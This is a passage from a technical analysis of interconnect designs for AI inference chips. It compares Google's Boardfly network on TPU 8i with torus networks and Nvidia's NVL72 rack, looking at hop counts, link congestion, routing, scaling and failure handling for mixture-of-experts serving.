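Hop counts are even less reliable for comparing different kinds of hardware. Ibarra and colleagues write that, in tests they had not yet published, a TPU torus often had lower latency for small expert-parallel messages than Nvidia's switched network, despite needing more hops. Even on one network, a shorter route is not always faster. *Naviq* (2026) simulated the network inside a chip and compared two sets of routes. The set with the lower average, 44.0 hops instead of 44.5, had a 17 percent longer delay for the slowest transfers, probably because more of its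 routes shared the same links.

### Spreading a model over more chips

Fewer hops can also make it worthwhile to use more chips for one model. With more chips, each one has fewer weights to read per step, but on a torus the exchanges take longer. For a model with 60 layers and as many weights as DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) at one byte each, the table adds the time to read the weights from TPU 8i's HBM to the time for 120 exchanges over the longest route, again assuming a microsecond per hop and no fixed delays.

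| Chips | Time to read the weights | Step, plain torus | Step, twisted torus | Step, Boardfly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.22 ms | 1.94 ms | – | 2.06 ms |
| 256 | 0.30 ms | 1.50 ms | 1.02 ms | 1.14 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.08 ms | 2.00 ms | 1.52 ms | 0.92 ms |

On either kind of torus, the step is shortest with 256 chips. With 1,024, the longer routes add more time than the faster reading saves. On Boardfly, the step keeps getting shorter, but the best result is only about a tenth faster than a twisted torus of 256 chips and uses four times as many chips. At 0.1 microseconds per hop, the plain torus also keeps improving up to 1,024 chips, where a step takes 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 0.16 on Boardfly.

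These are lower limits, since real steps also read the KV cache, do arithmetic and have fixed delays. The calculation also assumes that the weights divide evenly among the chips. With 256 experts per layer, using 1,024 chips would mean splitting individual experts, which requires further exchanges between chips.

Kushnir and colleagues describe the same choice between fewer and more chips. Their example of a question that chip architects ask Coco, their analysis system, is why the best configuration on a torus uses only 16-way expert parallelism, which spreads the experts over 16 devices, when the best one on a dragonfly uses 64-way. The paper presents no data for this example, but the pattern is plausible because longer routes make it less attractive to spread experts widely.

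The paper reports one simulated comparison of a torus with Boardfly. An architect used Coco to study a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips. Coco kept the batch size and the division of the model the same on both networks and produced timelines of the individual operations. Dispatch and combine took up different amounts of time on Boardfly than on the torus, and the bottleneck moved from the network to computation.

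This is the most direct evidence that Boardfly helps with the workload Google designed it for. However, it comes from a simulator at Google, and Kushnir and colleagues don't publish the speed-up, the model name or the number of chips. The change from network-bound to compute-bound execution could have shortened the step by 5 percent or by 50 percent.

Using the same configuration for both networks also favours Boardfly. It isolates the effect of the network, but a torus does worst when a model is spread across many chips, so an operator with a torus would probably choose a different configuration. In the table above, Boardfly is 54 percent faster than a plain torus if both use 1,024 chips. If the torus operator can switch to 256 chips, Boardfly's lead shrinks to 39 percent, or to about 10 percent if the torus is twisted.

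### Memory reads

Boardfly shortens a step by a smaller fraction when each chip has more data to read from HBM. In the example with 60 layers on 1,024 chips, the exchanges take 1.92 milliseconds per token on the plain torus and 0.84 on Boardfly. If each chip also reads 20 gigabytes of weights and KV cache, which takes 2.3 milliseconds, Boardfly shortens the step by about a quarter, from 4.2 to 3.2 milliseconds. If each chip reads all 288 gigabytes of its HBM, the step takes about 35 milliseconds and Boardfly shortens it by only 3 percent.

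Agents often work with long contexts, such as a large code base or the record of everything they have done so far. Long contexts produce large KV caches, which take longer to read from memory at each step. According to Telecompaper's *Google debuts specialised tensor accelerators for AI inference*, Google intends TPU 8i Max to relieve memory bottlenecks for agents with exceptionally long contexts. For these agents, memory is likely to limit speed before the network does.

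### Large batches

Operators often prefer large batches, which *SiFAR* (2026) describes as trading latency for throughput. Larger batches make the messages bigger, and in a mixture-of-experts model they also use more of the experts, so the chips have more weights to read. Both effects reduce the share of time spent on network hops.

A service can be fast with a fairly large batch. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* cites a DeepSeek system that produces about 250 tokens per second for each user while every GPU handles 64 requests and processes 256 tokens per step. For the larger vectors in the message-size example, 256 tokens per chip would limit Boardfly's advantage to 20 percent of each exchange, before counting fixed delays. Boardfly helps most when the operator accepts a higher cost per token to get very short steps. *Human-Less LLM Serving*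 (2026) notes that latency requirements limit the batch size, so services that promise fast responses are the most likely to operate this way.

### Communication behind computation

A chip can work on one group of tokens while another group's data is travelling. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes how this can hide the delay of an all-to-all during training. *Fine-grained Computation-Communication Overlap via Tile-level Signaling and Scheduling for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies the idea within a single layer by overlapping the experts' computation with the combine step.

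Suppose a chip alternates between two batches, and each needs 30 microseconds of computation per layer. The two exchanges take 32 microseconds on the torus and 14 on Boardfly. Without overlap, one batch takes 62 microseconds to get through a layer on the torus and 44 on Boardfly, a difference of 18. If the chip computes for one batch while the other waits for data, both batches together can get through a layer in about 62 microseconds on the torus. They still need 60 on Boardfly, because the chip has to compute for 30 microseconds per batch, so Boardfly's advantage shrinks from 18 microseconds to about two.

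Overlapping communication with computation works less well during fast decode. A token can't reach its experts until the dispatch ends, and its next layer can't start until the combine ends, so the chip needs other tokens to work on while it waits, and a small batch has few. Splitting the batch in two may also force the chip to read the same expert weights twice, unless they stay in SRAM. Small batches therefore keep most of Boardfly's benefit, while overlap removes much of it for large batches, which benefit less anyway.

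### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding weakens the premise that a model needs one full step per token. A small, fast model, called the drafter, guesses several tokens ahead. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass and discards everything from the first wrong guess onwards. If the drafter proposes "sat on a" and the main model would have written "sat on the", the main model keeps "sat on" and adds "the", producing three tokens in one pass. Ibarra and colleagues explain that the output is the same as without the drafter.

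The method works because the chip reads the main model's weights from memory only once per pass, whether it is checking one token or four. The extra arithmetic adds little time, since decode leaves the matrix units mostly idle.

The number of network exchanges per token falls as well. If each pass yields three tokens on average, 10,000 tokens need about 3,300 passes. The maximum saving from Boardfly then drops from 10.8 seconds to 3.6, not counting the drafter's own exchanges. The total wait also falls to about a third, so the percentage saving hardly changes as long as the messages stay small.

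But speculative decoding makes the messages larger, because the chips have to send the guessed tokens to their experts too. The DeepSeek system gets its 256 tokens per GPU from 64 requests with one regular and three guessed tokens each. In the message-size table, going from 64 to 256 tokens per chip cuts Boardfly's advantage from 39 to 20 percent of each exchange. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues listed speculative decoding as the first thing Google needed to optimise in its TPU software for outside customers. As its use on TPUs grows, hop delay will probably matter less.

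### Experts placed close together

Engineers can also shorten routes by keeping experts near the tokens that need them. They could give each cube of 64 chips a complete set of experts instead of spreading one set over 1,024 chips. All dispatch and combine traffic would then stay within a cube, where a torus needs at most six hops. Boardfly needs up to seven hops for 64 chips, or perhaps four if Google uses the spare optical links, so its advantage would be two hops at best.

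Keeping experts close together takes more memory. For the 671-billion-weight model, each chip has to hold 16 times as many weights, and reading them takes 1.2 milliseconds instead of 0.08. This suits operators who have spare memory and can accept somewhat longer steps. Operators who want the shortest possible steps still have to spread the weights widely, so the network's diameter still matters to them.

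Krause found that placement can matter more than the choice of network, although for a different kind of traffic. In a simulation, groups of 32 agents worked on the same query and needed the same content, such as a shared prompt. Placing related agents near one another on Boardfly reduced the number of links needed to deliver this content by 21.5 percent. Switching to Krause's own network, with equally good placement, reduced the number by only another 2.9 percent. Krause did not include a torus in this test, invented the workload, and simulated a machine of 8,400 groups, far larger than a Boardfly pod. Still, better placement needs no new hardware and works with any network.

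### Agents that wait for tools

In *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, Burke (2026), an analyst at the consultancy Futurum, writes that network latency "compounds at each step" when an agent chains model calls, and that it becomes the binding constraint on overall performance. Burke gives no measurements. The delays add up rather than compound, because a slow first call doesn't slow the second. Twenty calls of 500 tokens have the same total network delay as one call of 10,000 tokens.

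An agent may spend much of its time on work outside the model. A coding agent that writes 10,000 tokens at 10 milliseconds each spends 100 seconds on decode. If it also spends five minutes compiling code and running tests, the task takes 400 seconds, and Boardfly's maximum saving of 10.8 seconds is less than 3 percent of the total. The tools' output then goes through prefill, where messages are large and the number of hops hardly matters. An agent that calls only fast tools, or that thinks for a long time between calls, benefits about as much as a reasoning model does.

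Some agents work in the background with nobody waiting for each response. Ma and Patterson note that offline inference does not need low latency. Its operators care about cost per token and can use large batches, which benefit little from Boardfly's shorter routes.

Agents also run well on a torus. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports tests of Ironwood on AgentX, a benchmark of long conversations with many model calls. Running GLM-5.2 in FP8, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, at speeds of 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. The top speed is one token every 3.3 milliseconds. The torus evidently allowed such speeds, but the comparison includes the price of the chips and doesn't measure how much faster Ironwood would have been with fewer hops.

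## Where Boardfly is weaker: shared links and limited size

A hop count describes one message on an otherwise empty network. When all the chips send at once, messages queue for the same links, and an exchange can't end until the busiest link has carried all its traffic. That link's load depends on the traffic pattern and the number of chips.

### Even traffic on 1,024 chips

Suppose each of 1,024 chips sends one message of equal size to every chip, counting itself to keep the arithmetic simple. In the 8 × 8 × 16 torus, a message travels four hops on average along the long dimension, which has 2,048 one-way links, two for each chip. Each of these links therefore carries

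1,024 × 1,024 × 4 / 2,048 = 2,048 sender-receiver pairs.

Links in the two short dimensions carry half as many, because messages travel only two hops along each of those dimensions on average.

In Boardfly, the 32 chips of one group reach the 32 chips of another over one optical link, which carries traffic for 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of chips in each direction. If the links end at random chips, the copper links and the links on the boards carry similar loads on average, about 1,010 and 950 pairs respectively. For this traffic pattern, Boardfly's busiest links carry about half the load of the torus's busiest links.

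Comparing the networks' bisections gives the same result. A network's bisection is the smallest number of links that must be cut to split it into two equal halves. Splitting the torus across its long dimension cuts each of 64 rings in two places, or 128 links in total. Splitting Boardfly into two sets of 16 groups cuts 16 × 16 = 256 links, and other equal splits are unlikely to cut many fewer. In both networks, traffic for 512 × 512 pairs of chips has to cross the split in each direction, which again makes 2,048 pairs per link in the torus and 1,024 in Boardfly.

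These figures assume one link for each pair of groups and the same speed for every link in both networks. If a TPU 8i divides its bandwidth among seven equal links instead of the torus's six, each link is 14 percent slower, and Boardfly's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.7. The comparison also uses a plain torus. Camarero and colleagues calculate that a twisted torus of this shape spreads uniform traffic 71 percent better. Its busiest links therefore carry only about 1,200 pairs, and Boardfly with seven slower links would be no better than the twisted torus.

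The earlier comparison of message sizes also changes when link load includes the data that chips forward for one another, as it does in the next table. Each token's vector again goes to eight other chips, spread evenly over the machine. A link carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, and a hop takes a microsecond.

| Tokens per chip | Plain torus | Twisted torus | Boardfly | Reduction from plain torus | Reduction from twisted torus |
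|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 µs | 13 µs | 8 µs | 56% | 40% |
| 64 | 100 µs | 61 µs | 49 µs | 51% | 20% |
| 256 | 352 µs | 208 µs | 175 µs | 50% | 16% |

Boardfly's advantage over a plain torus barely shrinks as messages grow, because Boardfly has fewer hops and less traffic per link. Most of its advantage over a twisted torus disappears with larger batches.

The optical switches in the torus machines could link the chips into networks that handle all-to-all traffic better than either standard torus. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* describes a program that chooses the optical connections to maximise all-to-all throughput without changing the wiring inside each 64-chip cube. In simulation, its irregular networks were 1.6 times as fast as the best torus variants for all-to-all exchanges, averaged over several sizes. Part of Boardfly's lead in evenly spread traffic therefore comes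 from how Google arranges the torus links, and repositioning the mirrors in the optical switches might close that part of the gap.

### Fewer chips, same load

Boardfly does worse than a torus in smaller slices. Two groups always have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs between them, so a single optical link carries that many whether the slice has 32 groups or four. But the load on a torus link falls as the slice gets smaller. The table gives the number of pairs on the busiest torus links and on Boardfly's busiest optical links.

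| Chips | Plain torus | Twisted torus | Boardfly, one optical link per pair of groups | Boardfly, all 40 optical links of each group in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 75 | 1,024 | 79 |
| 256 | 256 | about 190 | 1,024 | 205 |
| 512 | 512 | – | 1,024 | 512 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | about 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With single links, the busiest links in a 256-chip Boardfly slice carry four times the load of the busiest links in a plain torus, so a large all-to-all would take about four times as long. The difference almost disappears if Google connects the unused optical links to groups inside the slice. This choice affects bandwidth more than the number of hops.

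*Rethinking Adaptive Routing on Dragonfly* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) reports the same effect in a simulation of a very similar network, a Dragonfly with 1,056 nodes in 33 groups. Each group has eight routers with four nodes apiece, much like Boardfly's eight boards of four chips, and one long link joins each pair of groups. When a job with evenly spread traffic occupied half the machine, its shortest routes could use only half of its groups' long links. Routing that stayed close to the shortest paths reached about half the throughput of the best method, which sent some packets through the idle half of the machine.

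A TPU job probably could not borrow links this way. Krause notes that slices have to be isolated from one another, and the other half of a busy pod would be running someone else's model.

### When one group sends to one other

Boardfly's single links between groups are most likely to become congested when many chips in one group send data to the same other group. If all 32 chips in group 1 send data to group 2, they share one direct link of about 200 gigabytes per second. Each chip then gets 6.25 gigabytes per second, although it can send up to 1,200 across all its links. In the torus, two neighbouring blocks of 32 chips can have 32 links between them.

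This could happen in a serving system that runs prefill on one group and decode on another. At DeepSeek-V3's 35 kilobytes per token, the KV cache for a 100,000-token request is 3.5 gigabytes and crosses a single link in 18 milliseconds, which few users would notice. If 32 such caches had to cross that link at once, the last would arrive after more than half a second. On the torus, each cache could use one of the 32 links, and all of them could arrive within about 18 milliseconds.

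Dragonfly networks address this problem with Valiant routing, which sends a packet first to a randomly chosen third group and from there to its destination. Group 1 can then use its links to all the other groups, which pass the data on to group 2. On Boardfly, such a packet may need three hops in each of three groups and two optical hops between them, so the longest route grows from seven hops to 11.

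A detour can relieve a busy link, but it sends each packet over two long links instead of one. Kim and colleagues found that a network that always detours therefore has only about half its normal capacity for evenly spread traffic. In their worst case, every node sends to the next group along, so shortest routes use only one of each group's long links. In the network that Wang and colleagues simulated, which has 32 long links per group, this limits throughput to 1/32, or about 3 percent. Valiant routing raises it to just under 50 percent, the most that this pattern allows.

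Engineers therefore want packets to detour only when the direct route is congested. A common method, called UGAL, multiplies each route's queue length by its number of hops and compares the results. If the direct route has seven hops and the detour has 11, a packet takes the detour once the direct route's queue is more than 11/7, or about 1.6, times as long as the detour's.

The sending router usually can't measure the queue for the long link directly, though, because that link is attached to another router in its group. It detects the congestion only after the queues in between have filled up. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, basic UGAL reached 12.5 percent of full throughput on the worst-case pattern. Their method, in which the routers of a group share a list of congested long links, reached 50 percent.

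More realistic traffic can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues also simulated Cosmoflow, a scientific workload that uses a tree-based all-reduce. At each level of the tree, the data moved between only a few pairs of groups and saturated the links between them. The job took 2.1 times as long with only shortest routes as it did with their method. Tensor parallelism also routinely uses all-reduce, so a poorly chosen schedule could produce the same bottleneck on Boardfly.

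Short detours inside a group can also help. If the copper link between two boards is busy, a packet can go through a third board and still use just one optical link. Wang and colleagues call these routes "almost-minimal". When each node sent to one other node in a random pattern, about a third of the congested routes were congested only inside a group.

Despite these weaknesses, six of the ten most powerful supercomputers in June 2026 used a Dragonfly-based network, according to Wang and colleagues. But these machines have dedicated routers that can choose between routes, so their results apply to Boardfly only if TPU 8i has similar routing.

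### How uneven expert traffic is

Mixture-of-experts models seldom produce traffic as lopsided as the worst case, because their routers spread tokens widely and developers train the models to use their experts about equally. *MoX* (Cohen, Amir and colleagues, 2026) recorded the choice of experts in DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model and found the traffic well balanced. The paper comes from researchers at the Technion in Israel and at Nvidia, Google's main competitor in this market.

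They also modeled a 1,024-chip Boardfly from Google's published figures, using DeepSeek traffic scaled up to about 4,000 experts, four on each chip. The busiest link carried up to 1.35 times the average load, and it was always an optical link between groups. The ratio is nearly as high, about 1.3, when traffic is spread evenly across all chips. With 5.5 hops per message and seven links per chip, the average link then carries traffic for about 800 pairs of chips, while an optical link carries it for 1,024. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from the wiring rather than from some experts being more popular than others.

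One cause is that some of Boardfly's links come in pairs. Cohen and colleagues write that Google doubles the capacity of certain connections to use all of each chip's bandwidth. This is consistent with each board having 11 copper links to only seven other boards. When traffic takes the shortest route, the extra capacity may sit partly idle while the single links fill up.

MoX, a routing method, reduces the load by sending fewer copies of each token. Normally a chip sends a token separately to each chip that needs it. With MoX, a chip that has received the token for its own experts can pass it on to the next chip that needs it. On the way back, chips along the route add up the experts' outputs, so fewer vectors cross the long links. When several chips could pass on the token, MoX chooses one using weights it calculates in advance for every link.

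On the Boardfly model, this cut the load on the busiest link by up to 47 percent for training batches and 42 percent for inference batches. Most of the improvement came from forwarding tokens. The method needs no new cables, but the software would have to forward tokens individually instead of in bulk. The figures are link loads, not measured times. With very small batches, fixed delays would matter more than the load.

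### What Google has said about routing

It isn't clear whether TPU 8i can route packets around congestion. The technical article by Gupta and Mugazambi gives the number of links and the maximum of seven hops, but neither it nor ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips describes a routing method. The seven-hop maximum suggests that packets normally take direct routes, since a detour through a third group can take 11 hops.

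The routers in earlier TPUs would make detours around busy links difficult if TPU 8i inherited them unchanged. The torus machines use fixed routing tables, so packets can't react to a busy link. According to *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, these machines also have only two virtual channels for preventing deadlock. A virtual channel is a separate queue for the same physical link. Without enough of them, packets can end up waiting for one another in a circle, so that none can move. Kim and colleagues' Dragonfly network needs two virtual channels for direct routes and three for detours.

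Google could still avoid many problems in software. The chips that take part in most collectives are known at compile time, so the compiler could spread the data over several groups. This is harder for a mixture of experts, because the destinations depend on the tokens, but that traffic is already fairly even.

### Why TPU 8t keeps the torus

A torus suits dense-model training because ring collectives send data only between neighbours. In pipeline parallelism, one block of chips passes its results to the next, and a torus can give every chip its own link for this. On Boardfly, all the data in the same transfer between two groups would share a single optical link unless the chips used indirect routes.

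The difference is smaller for large all-gathers. On a torus, each chip can receive data over six links at once, so each link needs to carry only a sixth of the array. A simple method on Boardfly would send one copy of the array to each board, a quarter to each chip, and the four chips would then exchange their quarters. Each link on the board would carry a quarter of the array, so the all-gather would take at least 1.5 times as long as on the torus. A more complicated schedule that sends extra copies over the copper cables could probably narrow the gap.

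*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) also found that a 3D torus does well in all-gathers. It compared the torus with a Clos network, which connects the chips through layers of packet switches. The torus was faster for all-gathers at every size because its nodes have more link bandwidth. In the other collectives, the Clos network eventually overtook it as the number of nodes grew. The comparison doesn't include Boardfly, but it supports keeping the torus for work in which all-gathers are common.

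Size alone would rule out Boardfly in its present form for TPU 8t. A pod of 9,600 chips would contain 300 groups of 32, and each group would need 299 optical links to reach all the others, but a Boardfly group has only 40. A torus needs only six links per chip, even at that size.

Amin Vahdat, who heads AI infrastructure at Google, described the choice as one between latency and bandwidth. He says in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) that Google's usual way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput, it supported bandwidth". Ma and Patterson gave a similar warning in January, writing that highly connected networks such as dragonflies "may diminish bandwidth but improve latency".

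The warning is only partly right for Boardfly. In an even all-to-all on 1,024 chips, Boardfly has more usable bandwidth than a plain torus. It has less bandwidth than the torus for transfers between neighbouring blocks, and also for all-to-alls in smaller slices unless Google uses the spare optical links. The torus's reputation for bandwidth comes mainly from training traffic.

The later TPU 8tx combines the same silicon as TPU 8t with a Boardfly network, according to Tom's Hardware. Google evidently considers the torus right for large-scale training, but not for everything the chip can do.

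### Growing beyond one pod

Boardfly's routes are short because every group connects directly to every other group, but this also limits a pod to 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. Krause considers a machine with 400,000 chips, in which each of the 12,500 groups would need 12,499 optical ports instead of 40.

The usual solution is to add another level to the hierarchy and connect whole pods. Each group has only five spare optical links, so a pod's 1,152 chips would share 180 links to other pods. Each additional optical hop can also add as many as three hops inside the group where it arrives, for a total of up to four.

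Krause's proposal, Shiftfly, keeps the boards and groups and changes only the optical connections between groups. Each group has a label of several symbols and links to the groups whose labels result from dropping its first symbol and adding a new one at the end. In a tiny version with two-symbol labels, a packet from group 01 to group 20 goes through group 12. The destination's label determines the route, so the groups don't need a routing table.

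Each of Shiftfly's groups can use its 40 optical ports to send to 20 groups and receive from 20. A packet can reach up to 20 groups in one optical hop, 400 in two, 8,000 in three and 160,000 in four, so four optical hops are enough for 12,500 groups. The packet then passes through five groups, with up to three hops in each, so the maximum is 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 hops.

| Chips | Boardfly, maximum hops | Shiftfly, maximum hops |
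|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 7 | 11 |
| 4,608 | 15 | 11 |
| 18,432 | 15 | 15 |
| 268,800 | 23 | 15 |
| 400,000 | 23 | 19 |

Shiftfly is worse in a single pod, where it needs two optical hops and Boardfly needs one. It is better at 400,000 chips, but only by 17 percent. The figures for the larger Boardfly machines depend on Krause's assumption that the five spare links per group connect the pods at random, since Google hasn't announced a Boardfly of that size. A cubic 3D torus with 400,000 chips would have a diameter of about 110 hops, far more than either design.

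Krause acknowledges that congestion would be a problem for Shiftfly too, because its routing rule provides only one path between two groups. Krause hasn't worked out how to add detours. Shiftfly's connections are also long and irregular, which would normally make the cabling impractical, but an operator with optical switches can set them with mirrors. Krause concludes that Boardfly is the right design for one pod.

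### The Moore bound

The theoretical minimum of four hops for 1,152 chips comes from a limit called the Moore bound. With *d* links per chip and a diameter of *D* hops, a network can have no more than

*N* = 1 + *d* [1 + (*d* − 1) + (*d* − 1)² + … + (*d* − 1)^(*D* − 1)]

chips. With seven links per chip and a diameter of seven, the limit is 391,910 chips. Boardfly connects 1,152.

The gap looks enormous partly because the bound is not a realistic target. A network reaches the bound only if every link leads to a chip that no other route of the same length or shorter can reach. With seven links per chip, a 50-chip network with a diameter of two achieves this. Krause notes that no network with a larger diameter reaches the bound exactly, apart from simple rings, and that engineers know of no near-optimal designs for large diameters.

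Boardfly's redundant links also come with advantages that the Moore bound doesn't measure. Most of its links are short, and only about one per chip has to be optical. In a network close to the bound, most of a chip's links would have to leave its rack. Boardfly's overlapping routes also let packets get around a failure, and its regular structure makes it easy to divide the pod among jobs.

### Whether serving needs a larger pod

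The limit of 1,152 chips is probably not a serious drawback for most inference. If a service has more users than one pod can handle, it can run another copy of the model in another pod. The copies answer different requests and don't need to exchange data in every layer, so the ordinary data-centre network is enough to connect them. ITPro also describes Pathways, Google's system for dividing inference work among several pods.

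A single copy of a model rarely needs so much memory. A full pod has 332 terabytes of HBM. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 0.2 percent of that at one byte each, and a model ten times as large would take up 2 percent. The rest is available for KV caches and additional copies.

A larger pod also would not make a single answer much faster, because adding chips could shorten only the time spent reading the weights. In the earlier example, with a 671-billion-weight model spread over 1,024 chips, reading the weights takes 0.08 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.84 milliseconds for the exchanges between chips.

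This might eventually change as the number of experts grows. Cohen and colleagues list models from Mixtral, with eight experts per layer, to Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model with 896. Even Kimi K3 could have one expert per chip within a Boardfly pod. A model with several thousand would need more than one expert on each chip, as in the projection by Cohen and colleagues, but this is already normal and doesn't require a larger network.

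A larger pod would be more useful when many copies of a model have to share data quickly. In post-training, for example, developers regularly send updated weights to the chips that generate text. Agents in different pods may also need the same long prompt and its KV cache. These transfers are large, so bandwidth between pods matters more than the number of hops.

### Slices and failures

Because any set of Boardfly groups is fully connected, the scheduler can build a slice from whichever groups are free. Shiftfly lacks this property. In Krause's tests, when groups were picked arbitrarily from a large Shiftfly machine, some had no path to others in the selection, at every size tried. The optical switches would therefore have to be reconfigured for every slice. This takes milliseconds to seconds, which is fine for a job that runs for days but a nuisance for many short ones.

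Full connection also simplifies repairs, because a spare group in the pod already has all the links it needs. If the replacement comes from outside the pod, the switches can connect it in the failed group's place. Krause calculates that this requires reconfiguring 40 optical connections, the same number as in Shiftfly. This is an outside analysis of how the design could work. Google hasn't published its repair procedure for TPU 8i.

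An inference job has less to restore after a failure than a training job, because its weights don't change. The new group has to load its share of the weights, and the system has to rerun prefill to rebuild any lost KV caches.

Smaller failures are harder to work around. With 40 optical links on 32 chips, a broken chip usually takes one or two links out of service, and each may be the only direct connection between two groups. Unless Google can connect a spare optical port instead, traffic between those groups then has to pass through a third group, which can take up to 11 hops. In a torus, the detour along a neighbouring ring is much shorter.

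Google probably has the software to handle such gaps. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* points out that even a torus becomes irregular when a link or switch fails. So Google must already be able to find routes and run collectives on irregular networks. It isn't known whether Google applies these methods to a Boardfly slice with a missing link or replaces the whole group.

Google may also have alternatives to Boardfly for some slices. According to ServeTheHome, Google said at Hot Chips that TPU 8i "supports multiple topologies", but the article names only Boardfly. The phrase could refer to small slices that use their spare optical links, or to a torus, which the chip has enough links to form. Either would reduce the load on the shared links in slices of 128 or 256 chips, where Boardfly with single links compares worst.

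## Other ways to connect inference chips

In both Boardfly and the torus, TPUs forward one another's data. Nvidia and Amazon instead put dedicated switches between their chips. Huawei keeps direct links but uses more of them, and other designs change the memory, which changes what the network is used for.

### Nvidia's switched rack

Nvidia's current rack for large models, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 Rubin GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's counterpart to ICI, connects every GPU to every switch in the rack. According to Tom's Hardware, each rack has nine switches. Data travels from one GPU to any other over two cables, with one switch between them.

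Nvidia lists 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth per Rubin GPU, a quarter more than a TPU 8i has on its links. It lists 19.2 TB/s of memory (HBM) bandwidth, 2.2 times that of a TPU 8i. Both figures are lower than the ones Nvidia gave at launch in January 2026, which were 3.6 TB/s for NVLink and 22 TB/s for HBM.

| | TPU 8i pod with Boardfly | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fast network | 1,152 | 72 |
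| HBM in the fast network | 332 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Link bandwidth per chip, both directions together | 2.4 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Usable per chip in an even all-to-all, each direction | about 0.2 TB/s | up to 1.5 TB/s |
| Longest route | 7 links, through 6 other TPUs | 2 links, through 1 switch |
| Packet switches | none | 9 |

The fourth row shows how much forwarding reduces the bandwidth a chip has for its own data. In an even all-to-all on 1,024 TPUs, the optical link between two groups carries traffic for 1,024 pairs of chips. At 200 gigabytes per second per link, each pair gets about 0.2 gigabytes per second, so a chip can send roughly 200 gigabytes per second in total, a sixth of its links' combined bandwidth. A Rubin GPU can use all its NVLink bandwidth for its own data. The gap is smaller on small slices. If two groups of TPUs used all 40 of their optical links to reach each other, each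 of the 64 chips could send roughly 400 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's design needs switches and cables to provide this bandwidth. Lockwood counts about 5,000 copper cables in one NVL72 rack, two miles in all. The design also limits the number of GPUs, because each switch in a single layer needs a port for every GPU. In a talk at the Hot Interconnects conference (HOTI), a vendor proposed connecting 2,304 processors through a single layer of 72 switches. Each switch would have 5,120 lanes, and the processors would use 4,608 of them. The usual alternative is a second layer of switches, which adds delay and uses more power.

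The largest NVLink network on sale in late 2026 connects 72 GPUs, which Converge Digest gives as the maximum for both Rubin and the previous generation, Blackwell. Nvidia also sells a Vera Rubin POD with 1,152 GPUs, as many chips as a Boardfly pod, but CUDO Compute, a cloud provider, describes it as 16 separate NVL72 racks. Each GPU has 0.45 TB/s of bandwidth between racks, or 15 percent of its NVLink bandwidth.

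### A model that fits in one rack and one that doesn't

Kimi K3, the Chinese model with 896 experts per layer, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,490 gigabytes in a four-bit format. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that six Rubin GPUs can hold them. Six TPU 8i chips could too, because a TPU 8i has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM as a Rubin GPU.

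The weights fill only 7 percent of an NVL72's memory, so a Boardfly pod's larger size isn't needed to hold them, but it could still make decoding faster. If all 72 GPUs share the weights and a batch uses every expert, each GPU reads 21 gigabytes per step, which takes 1.1 milliseconds. About 160 TPUs would take the same time, while 1,024 TPUs would take 0.17 milliseconds. In a model with 60 layers, the 120 exchanges over Boardfly's longest route would add 0.84 milliseconds at a microsecond per hop, bringing the total for 1,024 TPUs to about 1.0 milliseconds.

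The Nvidia rack's total time is 1.1 milliseconds plus the time for its exchanges. That total would be 1.3 milliseconds at 2 microseconds per exchange and 2.3 milliseconds at 10 microseconds. The TPUs would be faster in both cases, but they would use 14 times as many chips, and fixed delays in the TPU system would reduce their lead.

The rack can hold a model with up to about 39 trillion weights in the same format. A hypothetical model with 50 trillion weights, about 18 times the size of Kimi K3, would need 26.6 terabytes for its weights, which is the memory of 93 chips of either kind. On Boardfly, the weights would fit in three or more groups of one pod. On Nvidia's hardware, the model would have to span two racks, and the operator could divide it in two main ways.

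One option is to spread the experts of each layer over both racks, so about half of all expert traffic leaves the sender's rack. With 256 tokens per GPU, vectors of 8,192 two-byte numbers and eight destinations per token, each GPU sends 34 megabytes per exchange. Sending all of it within one rack takes 22 microseconds, while sending half of it to the other rack takes 75 microseconds.

The other option is pipeline parallelism, which puts half the layers in each rack. Each token's vector then crosses between the racks only once, which takes about 19 microseconds for the whole batch. But the racks process each token in turn, and each rack takes 9.6 milliseconds to read its weights, so a token takes 19 milliseconds instead of 9.6. The racks can alternate between two batches to preserve throughput, but each token still takes 19 milliseconds.

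A full Boardfly pod could read the same weights in 2.7 milliseconds, but again only because it has many more chips. With 144 TPUs, equal to the number of GPUs in two racks, the read would take 21 milliseconds.

At full size, Boardfly does not necessarily have more bandwidth than Nvidia's network. If Nvidia's network between racks delivered its full rate, an even all-to-all exchange over 1,152 GPUs could run at about 240 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with about 225 on a full Boardfly pod. Any advantage for Boardfly at that size would have to come from lower delay or from not needing the extra network cards and switches.

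Current software often doesn't use the whole network. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that, in tests with the DeepSeek R1 model, engineers spread a set of experts over at most 32 of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 during decode. On Nvidia's B200 servers, where NVLink connects only eight GPUs, they used at most eight, so the larger network clearly changed how they divided the model.

### Hop counts on different networks

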